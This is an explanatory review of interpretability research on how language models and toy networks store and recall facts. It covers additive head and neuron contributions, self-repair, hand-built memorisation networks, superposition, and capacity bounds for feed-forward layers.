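If the neurons' errors are even slightly correlated (ρ = 0.01), the accuracy of a vote among 1,000 neurons drops from 94% to 68%, and adding more neurons cannot raise it above about 69%.

Training could also make the correlation negative. Bagging trains each classifier separately, whereas training a network adjusts all its neurons together to reduce the error of their sum. One neuron can therefore come to cancel another's mistakes, as neuron 3 does for Ruth. With an average correlation of just −0.0005, the thousand neurons would be right nearly 99% of the time.

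The votes in Pythia aren't all weak, either, as the baseball neuron shows. So although the calculation shows that a network doesn't need strong individual neurons, Pythia may still rely on them. A direct test would be to measure m, s and the correlations for Pythia's neurons and check whether they predict the accuracy of the sum.

### Four kinds of contribution in factual recall

There is better evidence for addition at the level of heads and layers. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda propose that models recall facts additively, and they set three conditions for this:

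- several components each raise the score of the right answer relative to the average word
- these components have different kinds of effect on the rest of the vocabulary
- together they favour the right answer, even if it isn't the top choice of any one of them

The architecture guarantees that contributions add up, so the claim depends on how they differ and how weak each is alone. The three researchers illustrate this with a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 if a number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only when both conditions hold, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

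They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as the sport an athlete plays or the country a landmark is in, and kept only cases where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. Most of the work used Pythia 2.8B, the same model as *Fact Finding*. For each relation, they divided each head's contribution to the right answer between the tokens of the subject's name and those of the relation. If one source supplied over ten times as much as the other, they called it a subject head or a relation head accordingly. They called the rest mixed heads.

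L16H20, the head that reads the sport in *Fact Finding*, is a subject head for sports. When it is applied to the vector at the name, its top words are "basketball" and "NBA" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" and "FIFA" for David Beckham, while no word stands out for Stephen Hawking. Another such head produces "fight" when applied to the Colosseum. Subject heads respond to the name regardless of the question. For example, with the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still adds noticeably to the score for "basketball".

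The mixed heads come closest to a partial sum that one can inspect directly. The table shows the words that one of these heads, L22H15, promotes most after "plays the sport of", with their contributions in brackets.

| Athlete | From the name | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball (0.40) | games (1.08), basketball (1.03) | basketball (1.43), games (1.35) |
| Mike Trout | baseball (0.52) | games (0.61), baseball (0.60) | baseball (1.13), players (0.99) |
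| Tom Brady | football (0.89) | football (0.56), games (0.55) | football (1.46) |

For Jordan and Trout, the relation alone would put "games" slightly ahead of the right sport, but the smaller contribution from the name puts the right sport first. The two sources aren't fully separate, because some information about the athlete has already moved to the relation tokens by the time the head reads them. When the researchers blocked that movement for Brady, "football" dropped from first to tenth among the words that the head promoted from the relation. Splitting a contribution by token position therefore shows where the head read the information, which may not be where the information came from.

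Across the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. The feed-forward figure covers the layers at the final position, not the ones that look up facts at the subject's name. Feed-forward layers at the final position mostly promote the right category without favouring the right member of it. For Michael Jordan's sport, their combined output ranks "squash" and "skiing" near the top, and for the Eiffel Tower's country, the ranking starts with "Niger" and the first token of "Burkina Faso".

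The researchers also removed each group's direct path to the output and measured the increase in loss. For sports, the loss rose by 17% without the subject heads, 254% without the relation heads, 346% without the mixed heads and 483% without the feed-forward layers. Removing the feed-forward contribution reduced the typical probability of the right sport from about 51% to 2%. Components that can't distinguish one athlete from another therefore matter a lot when the answer has to compete with the entire vocabulary. The increase for subject heads is probably small because mixed heads also read the name. The balance between groups varied greatly across relations. Removing the relation heads increased the loss by 710% for the countries of landmarks but only 11% for the main nutrient in a food.

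GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B have the same three types of head, but in Pythia 6.9B relation heads often favour the right answer because more information about the subject has already reached the relation tokens. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda conclude that larger models may use more sophisticated circuits. Their dataset is small and consists mostly of common answers such as sports and countries. They also acknowledge that the boundary between mixed heads and the other types is somewhat arbitrary. The evidence for several distinct contributions is strong, but I expect the exact shares to change with the prompts.

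### Feed-forward updates as changes to the vocabulary

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, apply the same arithmetic to single neurons. If a neuron adds hᵢvᵢ to the stream, and u_w is the unembedding row for a word w, the update multiplies the word's weight in the softmax by

exp(hᵢ · (u_w · vᵢ))

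before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A contribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the weight. The factor u_w · vᵢ depends only on the model's weights, so each neuron has a fixed ranking of the vocabulary, and the prompt only determines how strongly the neuron applies it.

The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer from a 12-layer GPT-2 and from the 16-layer Wikipedia model used in the earlier key-value study. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 words that each neuron promoted most. In GPT-2, one neuron's list included "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model, the students could assign 55% of the words to a concept, compared with 37% in GPT-2. They also found concepts in random vectors with similar statistics, but could assign only 23% and 16% of those words, respectively.

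Whole layers were harder to read than single neurons. Excluding concepts such as punctuation and common function words, the students could explain only 20% of the top words of a layer's output in the Wikipedia model and 12% in GPT-2. Partial sums can still be readable when used for a specific comparison, such as basketball with baseball. That comparison needs only one number, which can be clear even when the sum's top words seem unrelated and a reader given no hint can't find a theme in them.

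The updates mostly change which word ranks first by raising scores rather than lowering them. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues examined the ten neurons with the largest updates in each layer. When a layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place, the strongest of these neurons added 8.5 to its score on average. When a layer moved the leading word out of first place, the ten neurons' average contribution to that word was about zero (0.1), which suggests that other words had overtaken it. In the last few layers, however, some neurons sharply lowered the leading word's score.

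An intervention supports these readings. The researchers picked ten neurons that promote words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. A neuron's fixed ranking of words is therefore useful evidence of what the neuron does when it is active, but it doesn't explain why the neuron is active for one athlete and not another.

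### Tests on newer models

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how models recall facts that change over time. For example, the right continuation of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but for 2020 it is Juventus. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families, they blocked attention to the year from different positions and found that information about the year reaches the answer by two routes. In early to middle layers, it moves to the tokens of the name. From the middle layers onwards, it also moves directly to the last position. They report that the contributions of the two routes add up, that most prompts use both, and that the balance varies by relation in a similar way across the four models.

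Copying the vector at the last token of the subject's name from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year raised the score of the answer for the first year and lowered that of the answer for the second. It hardly affected the subject's answers for other years. A general "year" vector, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The contribution through the name is therefore mostly specific to that person in that year.

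This extends the additive picture to newer models. Their upper feed-forward layers turn the year into a preference for the right team, whereas Pythia's feed-forward layers at the last position promoted a category without favouring the right answer. Niwa and colleagues also define a route as a path that information takes rather than a separate set of components, so the same head or layer could serve both routes.

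Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested whether dividing the sum makes it easier to read. They trained linear probes on five examples of each of five relations, such as "child", to identify which relation a sentence expressed. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, probes that received the heads' contributions separately were right about 90% of the time. Probes that received the undivided attention state were right 75% to 87% of the time, so adding the heads together hides some information. When the probes received only what the heads had read from the first-named entity, summed over heads, accuracy was about 60%. Popovič and Färber stress that their attributions explain the probe's decision and not the model's computation, so the results are evidence that separate contributions are informative but don't show that the model combines them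 as the probe does.

### Self-repair

A component that contributes a lot to the output isn't always necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They expected that removing a layer would reduce the output score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the removal could also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the reduction was smaller than the direct contribution.

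They traced the difference to two responses. After they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model showed this backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had attributed such behaviour to dropout.

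The second response, the weakening of a correction, does not require a backup component. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score for "basketball" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though the head's direct contribution was 1. With the head in place, a partial sum taken between the head and the neuron would overstate the final score.

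Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text when they removed single heads, in several model families. The repair was incomplete and very uneven, and for the same head, later components might compensate for almost nothing on one token and overcompensate on another. The change in σ alone offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this figure as a rough indication. Part of what looks like repair is therefore a side effect of normalisation. A few neurons often accounted for much of the remaining repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

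Because of this problem, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda removed only the direct paths to the output, so later components had nothing to react to. Their loss figures measure what each group contributed directly to the answer, and the model might recover some of the loss if later components could respond.

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for self-repair. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a current estimate of the answer, and many layers reduce its error. If an earlier component fails, more error remains, and a later one corrects it. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the error had already been reduced. However, some heads with basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, didn't seem to have any backup.

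If the hypothesis is right for factual recall, later layers respond to the partial sum, so the votes would not be independent. In the example with four players, neuron 3 might subtract 3 for Babe Ruth because neurons 1 and 2 had wrongly favoured basketball. Removing neuron 1 would then also change neuron 3's entries, so the tables would be exact for the intact network but could not predict its behaviour with a neuron removed.

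## What do small networks do when they memorise?

Claims about memorisation are hard to test in a language model. Its training text is too large to check in full, its neurons serve many tasks at once, and an athlete's name may contain hints about the sport. A toy network with a single layer of neurons avoids these problems. The researcher writes the training data and can choose the labels at random, so there is no rule to find. The researcher can also inspect every weight and compare the network with one built by hand. Google DeepMind's team also trained toy networks but published only a summary of their negative results. Other researchers have since described their toy networks in detail, and some of the mechanisms are quite simple.

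### Recognising eight athletes

In *Computation in Superposition*, the 2026 study of eight athletes' names, a network receives a first name and a surname. It should output "famous" if the two belong to the same athlete and "not famous" otherwise. Each name has its own input, which is 1 when the name is present and 0 when it isn't.

The researchers first solved the task by hand with six neurons. Each neuron covers four athletes. It receives +1 from each of their first names and surnames, plus a constant of −1, so it fires only when both names come from its group. Neuron 1 covers Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning and Lionel Messi, so it also fires for "Peyton Ruth".

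The other neurons compensate for this mistake. Each athlete activates exactly three neurons. The network adds up the activations and subtracts 2.5, so a name passes only if three neurons fire.

| Name | Neurons that fire | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | none | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 | not famous |

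We can show why this never fails by assigning each athlete a different three-digit binary number, such as 111 for Babe Ruth and 101 for Peyton Manning. Neurons 1 to 3 cover the athletes with a 1 in the first, second or third digit, and neurons 4 to 6 cover those with a 0 in those positions. A first name and a surname activate one neuron for every digit on which their numbers match, and only the two halves of a real name match on all three. Of the 56 wrong combinations, 24 match on two digits and narrowly miss the threshold, 24 match on one, and eight match on none. Each extra digit doubles the number of athletes and requires two more neurons, so 64 athletes need only 12 neurons.

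This is a small working example of single-step detokenisation, the hypothesis that Pythia's neurons each detect several athletes and that their errors cancel out in the sum. But it is easier than the real problem, because no two of its athletes share a first name or surname. If athletes 111 and 000 had the same first name, that name would need connections to all six neurons, and the network would accept it with any of the eight surnames.

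### Two neurons that cancel

The researchers then trained a network with six neurons, just enough for the additive method. A couple of its neurons raised the score for famous names in this way. Others formed pairs that lowered the score for wrong combinations, a method the researchers hadn't anticipated.

In this subtractive method, each first name has an arbitrary score and the matching surname has the opposite score. For example, Babe could be +1 and Ruth −1, while Peyton is +2 and Manning −2. A pair of neurons computes ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the two scores, and both outputs count against the name. For Babe Ruth, s is 0, so both neurons output 0. For Peyton Ruth, s is 1 and the first neuron fires, while for Babe Manning, s is −1 and the second fires.

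Two neurons are therefore enough for any number of athletes, again provided that no name appears in two pairs. In practice, precision would set a limit, because with scores from 1 to 1,000 the network would have to distinguish 999 from 1,000. In a two-neuron network, adding random noise to every weight, at about 10% of the weight's size, was enough to lower accuracy, although further training restored it. Two-neuron networks also needed some help, such as suitable starting weights, to learn the method reliably.

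The subtractive method produces the same two zeros for every famous name, so a later layer could not use them to look up a person's sport. In the additive network, Babe Ruth activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 and Peyton Manning activates 1, 3 and 5, which is enough to tell them apart. A cancelling pair might still be useful for deciding whether a name belongs to any known athlete, which layer 1 of Pythia seems to help with.

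The mixture of methods is a warning for anyone studying a larger model. The researchers looked for the additive method and found it, but if they had stopped there, their explanation would have covered only some of the neurons.

### A table of random bits

A network that recognises names only has to answer yes or no, and the answer is the same for every correct pair. To make a network store arbitrary facts, the task needs answers that vary unpredictably from pair to pair. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) uses an m × m table of random bits. The first input token selects the row, the second selects the column, and the network must output the bit in that cell. The author was thinking of questions about athletes, where one token is the person and the other is the requested attribute.

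When each token has its own input, neuron i computes

hᵢ(a, b) = ReLU(wᵢ(a) + wᵢ′(b) + cᵢ)

for row a and column b. We can write out its activation for every pair as a table of the same size as the target, and the output is a weighted sum of these tables. In an example from the report, two neurons reproduce a table of three rows and three columns exactly.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
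| Row 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 |

Neuron 1 receives +1 from rows 1 and 3 and from columns 1 and 3, with a constant of −1, so it fires only where one of those rows crosses one of those columns. Neuron 2 does the same for rows 1 and 2 and column 2.

These are the lookup tables of the previous section, but their contents are restricted. A neuron's table with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 entries, but 201 numbers determine all of them. The network has to find restricted tables whose sum matches random data, which resembles approximating a large matrix by a sum of simpler ones.

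Trained networks could reproduce the whole table once they had about m²/2 parameters, which is two bits per parameter. The best hand-built solution reached 1.58 bits per parameter (log₂ 3, the most that a weight with three possible values can store). The trained networks spread the solution over all their neurons, used weights of many sizes, and subtracted tables as well as adding them. The author could describe the kind of problem the network solves but not how it selects the tables, and concluded that the mechanism remained partly unexplained.

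### The hand-coding challenge

In July 2026, Linsefors and Bushnaq proposed such a comparison as a test of understanding. If researchers know how a network stores facts, they should be able to write down weights, without training, that store about as many facts as a trained network does.

The facts in their challenge are random pairs of tokens, each with one of several labels. The labels are also random, except that each occurs about equally often. The network has learned a set of facts if it gives the correct label the highest score for every pair. The researchers search for the largest set it can learn.

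The first experiments used a one-layer transformer in which every component could be switched on or off. Adding the feed-forward layer helped most by far, letting the network learn 60% to 373% more facts, depending on the other settings. With the feed-forward layer present, adding normalisation increased the number of facts learned by 2% to 42%. Residual connections, bias terms and the choice between ReLU and GELU usually made less difference.

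Networks mostly did better when they added one vector for the first token to one for the second than when they used learned attention. This suggests that attention only needs to bring information about the two tokens to the same position. The lookup layers in Pythia receive a similar sum.

A network can sometimes hold more facts than it learns in training. One architecture, with normalisation and ReLU but without bias terms or a residual connection, did almost as badly as having no feed-forward layer. A commenter took a network without normalisation that had learned 672 facts and copied its weights into this architecture. It got all 672 right, although training it directly with gradient descent, the usual method, had never produced more than 504.

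For the challenge itself, Linsefors and Bushnaq removed everything except the part that does most of the storage:

h = ReLU(A(first token) + B(second token))

scores = U h

A and B give each token a vector with one number per neuron, and U turns the activations into a score for each label. The network has fewer neurons than there are possible tokens in each position. Contestants may use formulas and step-by-step procedures but not gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser, which would produce working weights without an explanation of them.

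### Labels that win by silence

One design for a small network that memorises assigns each label a set of neurons. Each neuron serves several labels, and the sets overlap as little as possible. For a given input, all the correct label's neurons stay silent, while each wrong label should have at least one neuron that fires.

The reason is that ReLU turns every negative input into exactly 0, so inactive neurons all have the same value, which the output weights can easily detect. Active neurons can have many different values, so a wrong label with two strongly active neurons could outscore the right label with three weakly active ones.

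For each neuron, the procedure lists all the facts whose labels use it and sets the input weights as follows:

1. The most frequent tokens in each position get −1.
2. If a fact contains none of those tokens, both of its tokens get 0.
3. All remaining tokens get +1.

For example, a neuron might serve only the label "basketball", where the facts with this label are Michael Jordan, Michael Cooper and Tim Duncan. The most frequent token, "Michael", gets −1. To keep the example small, no surname gets −1. "Tim" and "Duncan" get 0, and every other name gets +1. The sum is −1 + 1 = 0 for Michael Jordan and Michael Cooper, and 0 + 0 = 0 for Tim Duncan, so the neuron does not fire for any of them. It fires for George Brett, where the sum is 1 + 1 = 2.

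The output weight from each neuron to the labels it serves is −2, and all other output weights are 0. For a basketball player, the label "basketball" therefore scores exactly 0, the highest possible score, while for George Brett this neuron alone contributes −4 to it. No wrong label can score higher than the right one, so the network fails only when all the neurons for some wrong label also output 0 and the two labels tie.

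A single neuron cannot avoid such accidents, because of the same conflict over swapped names as before. If it is silent for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also be silent for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Using several neurons per label can solve this if they fail on different names. But each neuron then has to serve more labels, so more of its input weights have to be −1 or 0 and it fires less often. Linsefors and Bushnaq found the best compromise by trying different settings.

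### How close the hand-built network comes

If 90% accuracy is enough, a trained network stores about 9.7 times as many facts as the hand-built one. The number of facts each can store grows at nearly the same rate, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. When every fact has to be right, the gap widens as the networks grow, and in one comparison the trained network stored about 27 times as many. Linsefors and Bushnaq suspect a flaw in their procedure.

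They also tried a hybrid, setting the input weights by hand and training only the output weights. This stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than full training at either level of accuracy. It did much better than a network with random input weights and trained output weights, so the hand-set input weights help. The designed storage layers in Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) come within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained ones, though on a different version of the task.

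The weights look less alike than these factors might suggest. Hand-built input weights are always −1, 0 or 1. In a network trained on the same number of facts, the input weights have a similar distribution, with a narrow cluster around zero and two broader clusters, one on each side. In a network trained on as many facts as it can hold, they are much more spread out. The output weights differ more, because the hand-built ones have only two values, while most of the trained ones are clearly positive or clearly negative.

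The trained and hand-built networks differ most in their activations. The trained networks seem to store facts as patterns of active neurons, whereas the hand-built network uses patterns of inactive ones. The hand-built solution may therefore be better described as a different method than as an imperfect copy of what training finds. However, this comparison is based on plots of the weights and activations, and Linsefors and Bushnaq present it as surface-level observations.

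### A perfect score from the wrong mechanism

Another of their constructions shows why equal performance would not settle the question. It gives each possible first token its own neuron. "George" uses large negative weights to switch off every neuron except the George neuron. The surname then adds the label's number to the remaining neuron. If baseball is label 1 and basketball is label 2, "Brett" adds 1 to the George neuron.

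To turn this activation h into an answer, the network can give each label c the score

2ch − c² = h² − (h − c)²

which is highest for the label closest to h. The c² term needs one additional neuron that is always on. With n possible tokens in each position, n + 1 neurons can then store a label for all n² pairs without a single error.

This breaks the rules of the challenge, which requires fewer neurons than tokens. One commenter proposed ignoring the tokens that have no neuron, and estimated from the published plots that even this version would store more facts than the silent-neuron method. Training is very unlikely to find this solution, in which only two neurons are active for each fact and the facts are written into the weights one by one. A contestant could therefore win on capacity without learning anything about trained networks.

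The same problem may already have arisen with solutions found by AI agents. Bushnaq reported in the comments that, after a few days of work with Dan Braun, agents had written solutions that performed about as well as the trained networks and sometimes slightly better. Bushnaq had then asked the agents for solutions whose weights and activations also resembled the trained ones, and wanted to check the results further before publishing them. If the results hold up, the solutions will close the gap in performance, but they will explain the trained networks only if they also predict something else about them, such as which new pairs a network will confuse or what happens when someone changes a particular neuron.

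Another commenter reported a formula for storing facts in bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions instead of using ReLU, but couldn't transfer it to the ReLU network. With that formula, adding one fact requires changing how all the others are stored. If trained feed-forward layers behave similarly, no particular weights would be dedicated to facts about Michael Jordan.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

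The additive network uses six neurons to recognise eight athletes, so it can't give each athlete a separate neuron. Computation in superposition means computing more non-linear functions than a layer has neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed a one-layer network that computes the AND of every pair of inputs this way (*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, 2024). It has been hard to establish whether training finds such solutions.

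Braun and other researchers seemed to have an example in 2025. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. A naive solution would give 50 of the inputs one neuron each and ignore the rest. For active inputs between −1 and 1, the average squared error is 1/6 for an ignored input and 0 for the others, or about 0.083 overall. The trained network had a lower error.

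Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side effect of the design. The residual connection leaked a little of each input into the outputs for the others, so the feed-forward layer was effectively learning

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the leaks. The network lowered its error by using its neurons to fit M. When the researchers removed M, the advantage over the naive solution disappeared. A network that had trained with the leaks also went straight back to the naive error after further training without them, so the leaks had not merely helped it to find a better solution.

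Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of the average squared error. Heimersheim had also worked on the negative result.

Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on half the inputs and none on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The average square is 0.5 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so squared error favours ignoring half the inputs. The average fourth power is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.41 in the second, so fourth-power error favours handling all of them imperfectly. Accordingly, the networks trained with squared error learned 50 inputs and ignored the other 50, while those trained with any of the higher powers the researchers tried learned all 100 about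 equally well.

The network gives each input a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that fire when the input is positive. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The input weights are about 0.34 for neurons in the codeword and slightly negative for the others, and the output weights approximately reverse the encoding. To test whether the codeword identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one input and moved them to the codeword neurons of another. The output changed to the second input in every case. This kind of test checks more than matching performance, because it requires predicting what the trained network will do after an intervention.

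They also rebuilt the network from a list of codewords and just three numbers: the input weight inside a codeword, the input weight outside it, and the overall scale of the output.

| Network | Error relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained | 1.00 |
| Three numbers, codewords from the trained network | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, designed codewords with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, designed codewords without this adjustment | 1.67 to 1.90 |
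| 50 inputs exact, 50 ignored | about 28 |

Which codewords the trained network uses evidently doesn't matter much, as long as they overlap little. Small differences between the weights inside a codeword account for part of the remaining gap. Neurons that serve more codewords tend to have smaller weights, but this explains only about two thirds of the variation.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same dependence on the training objective in 400 small networks. They measured how much the other features interfere when one is read out, relative to the lowest average possible for the number of dimensions. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error were almost exactly at this minimum, while those trained on squared error were about 19 to 32 times above it. But random codes reach the minimum too, so low interference isn't evidence that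 training produced a special arrangement of features. This fits the finding that designed codewords work about as well as learned ones.

Language models train on the probability they give the next token, not on squared errors or fourth powers. Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) uses an objective closer to theirs. Its network receives a weighted sum of the vectors for a few tokens and must give those tokens equal probability, and almost none to the rest of a much larger vocabulary. Training again produced binary codes, with a seemingly random set of neurons for each token, and the output weights used exactly the same sets.

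A Bloom filter checks whether an item belongs to a list. Each item is assigned a few random positions in a row of switches, and adding the item to the list turns those switches on. The filter accepts an item if all of its switches are on. It never rejects an item that is in the list, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't, because the listed items have together turned on all of its switches. Gibson saw this kind of mistake in the trained network. Occasionally a token from outside the set received about as much probability as the correct ones, and in the example examined in detail, the correct tokens' codes together covered all of that token's neurons. Tokens with a single uncovered neuron received much less probability.

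Both hand-built networks combine several weak tests. In the additive network, a name passes only if all three of its neurons fire, and in the challenge a label wins only if all of its neurons are silent. A wrong answer may pass the test at any one neuron, but it rarely passes them all. Gibson's analysis doesn't explain why the trained network makes the probabilities so equal. Gibson also stresses that there is no evidence of Bloom filters in language models.

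Training doesn't always produce sparse codes like these. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a dense circuit for computing the AND of every pair of inputs, in which the weights take only two values and the neurons are not divided into small codewords. The form of superposition seems to depend on the task as well as the training objective, so it is risky to assume that factual recall uses either the sparse or the dense form.

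The networks with readable codes also had an easier task than storing facts. Computing the ReLU of an input, or giving equal probability to a set of tokens, follows the same rule for every input or token, and only the choice of codeword is arbitrary. In the challenge and the table of random bits, the answers are arbitrary, so the weights have to contain them. A short description can explain how such a network stores its answers, but it can't specify the answers. The storage method in these networks is only partly known.

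## How many facts can a feed-forward layer hold?

The size of a network limits its fact capacity, which is the largest number of arbitrary associations its weights can hold. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) defines a fact as a link from a key vector, such as the one for "Michael Jordan", to a value vector, such as the one for "basketball". A layer stores a set of facts if its output for every key has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other. Capacity also matters for interpreting networks, because some of the most readable ways to store facts use far too many weights.

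### The counting bound

If F names each have one of L possible answers, there are L^F possible tables. A network with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings, and each setting produces one table. To be able to store any table, it therefore needs

bW ≥ F · log₂ L

For 1,500 athletes and three sports, the right-hand side is 1,500 × 1.58, or about 2,400 bits. The five feed-forward layers of the effective model in Pythia have roughly 260 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, which is close to what researchers have measured in other models, they could hold about 520 million bits, over 200,000 times as much. So the athletes' sports alone would not require Pythia to pack its facts tightly, and any pressure to share neurons must come from everything else these layers store.

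### Adding facts together in one matrix

The simplest storage device is a linear associative memory, a single matrix that is the sum of one piece per fact:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Each piece is an outer product, a matrix that turns any input x into the value v multiplied by the dot product k · x. If the keys have length 1, looking up key i gives

W kᵢ = vᵢ + Σ vⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ), summed over all j ≠ i

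The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference. Each other fact adds its value in proportion to how much its key resembles the one in the query. Keys at right angles to each other would remove the interference, but a space of d dimensions can contain at most d such keys.

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that tolerating small overlaps allows far more facts to be stored. As with the scrambled codes for names, two random vectors of length 1 overlap by only about 1/√d. Another stored fact usually changes a wrong answer's score by the product of two such overlaps, one between its key and the query and one between its value and the wrong answer, which is about 1/d. These contributions have random signs, so F of them add up to about √F/d, which stays below the right answer's score of 1 until F approaches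 d².

With d = 1,000 dimensions and F = 10,000 facts, wrong answers score about 0, give or take 0.1, and the matrix makes no mistakes. With 100,000 facts, they vary by about 0.32, and a few of the 100,000 wrong answers will score above 1. Because the right answer must score higher than every wrong answer for every key, the true limit is d² divided by some power of log F.

This proof requires every key to have a different answer. If hundreds of athletes share the value "basketball", their values overlap completely, and the capacity can fall to about d. A linear memory is poorly suited to storing athletes' sports, both for this reason and because it can't compute an AND of two name tokens.

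### Why the hidden layer helps

Nichani and colleagues proved that a feed-forward layer with m neurons and d dimensions can store about md facts, up to logarithmic factors. The layer has 2md weights, so its capacity grows nearly in proportion to its size. They also proved that no method can do much better.

The idea of the proof is to give the neurons random input weights and put the facts in the output weights. Each neuron's output vector is a sum over all the facts, in which each value has a weight that depends on how the neuron responds to the corresponding key. With enough neurons, the random parts average out and the layer computes approximately

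output(q) = Σ vⱼ (kⱼ · q)^p

for some whole number p. An exact match still counts as 1, but with p = 3 an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001. More neurons give a better approximation to this formula, which is why the capacity grows with m. (The full proof uses a more complicated version of this construction.)

According to Dugan and colleagues, the proof guarantees success only with about F · log¹² F parameters, compared with F · log F for the counting bound when there are as many answers as facts. For 10,000 facts, the eleven extra factors of log F multiply to about 40 billion, so the guarantee is of little use at realistic sizes. The construction does much better in experiments.

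A theorem of this kind also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that, under certain conditions, gradient descent can reach a capacity of about md in a one-layer transformer.

Nichani and colleagues proved that the attention matrices of a one-layer transformer can store facts about as efficiently as its feed-forward layer can. Capacity therefore doesn't explain why language models seem to keep facts in their feed-forward layers.

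### A layer built by solving equations

Dugan and colleagues designed a storage layer that matches the growth rate of the counting bound. It is a gated layer, a type common in newer models, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, σ(g · x) and a · x, where σ is a non-linear function. The vectors g and a are both input weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each answer a short code. For each answer, find the output vector that best separates it from the others, and multiply that vector by a random matrix. The code needs only about log L numbers, times a factor that depends on how crowded the value vectors are.
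2. Choose the weights g at random. The gate σ(g · k) is then a known number for every key.
3. Solve for the weights a. With the gates fixed, the outputs are linear in these weights, so each fact gives one linear equation for each number in its code. For almost any set of keys, a solution exists once there are enough neurons.
4. Expand the code back to d dimensions with the same random matrix, transposed. The result isn't exactly the vector from step 1, but it is close enough for the right answer to win.

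The first half of the layer, which turns keys into codes, is the encoder, and the expansion is the decoder. The two output matrices multiply into a single matrix, so the result is an ordinary gated layer.

The encoder is easy to follow in a special case. Suppose the key for Michael Jordan has +1 in the position for "Michael", −1 in the position for "Jordan" and 0 elsewhere. If the gate is ReLU applied to each position, only the "Michael" neuron is active. That neuron multiplies the −1 by its weight for "Jordan", so a weight of −5 produces an output of 5. The weight matrix is therefore the table of answers with the signs reversed. This resembles the hand-coding challenge solution that gave each first name its own neuron.

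The design works for nearly all keys, and for any values that a layer could tell apart. Its size depends on the values' decodability, which measures how clearly the best possible output for each answer distinguishes it from the closest alternative. Decodability explained over 97% of the variation in size among both designed and trained layers. This suggests that the same difficulty affects both, but they may still use different methods, since any layer that stores facts has to separate the answers.

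Trained layers needed about one-twentieth as many parameters as layers built by the procedure to store the same facts. When gradient descent trained the encoder and decoder separately, the gap shrank to a factor of about 4. So most of the inefficiency comes from how the procedure sets the weights, and less comes from splitting the layer into an encoder and a decoder.

### The Hebbian layer

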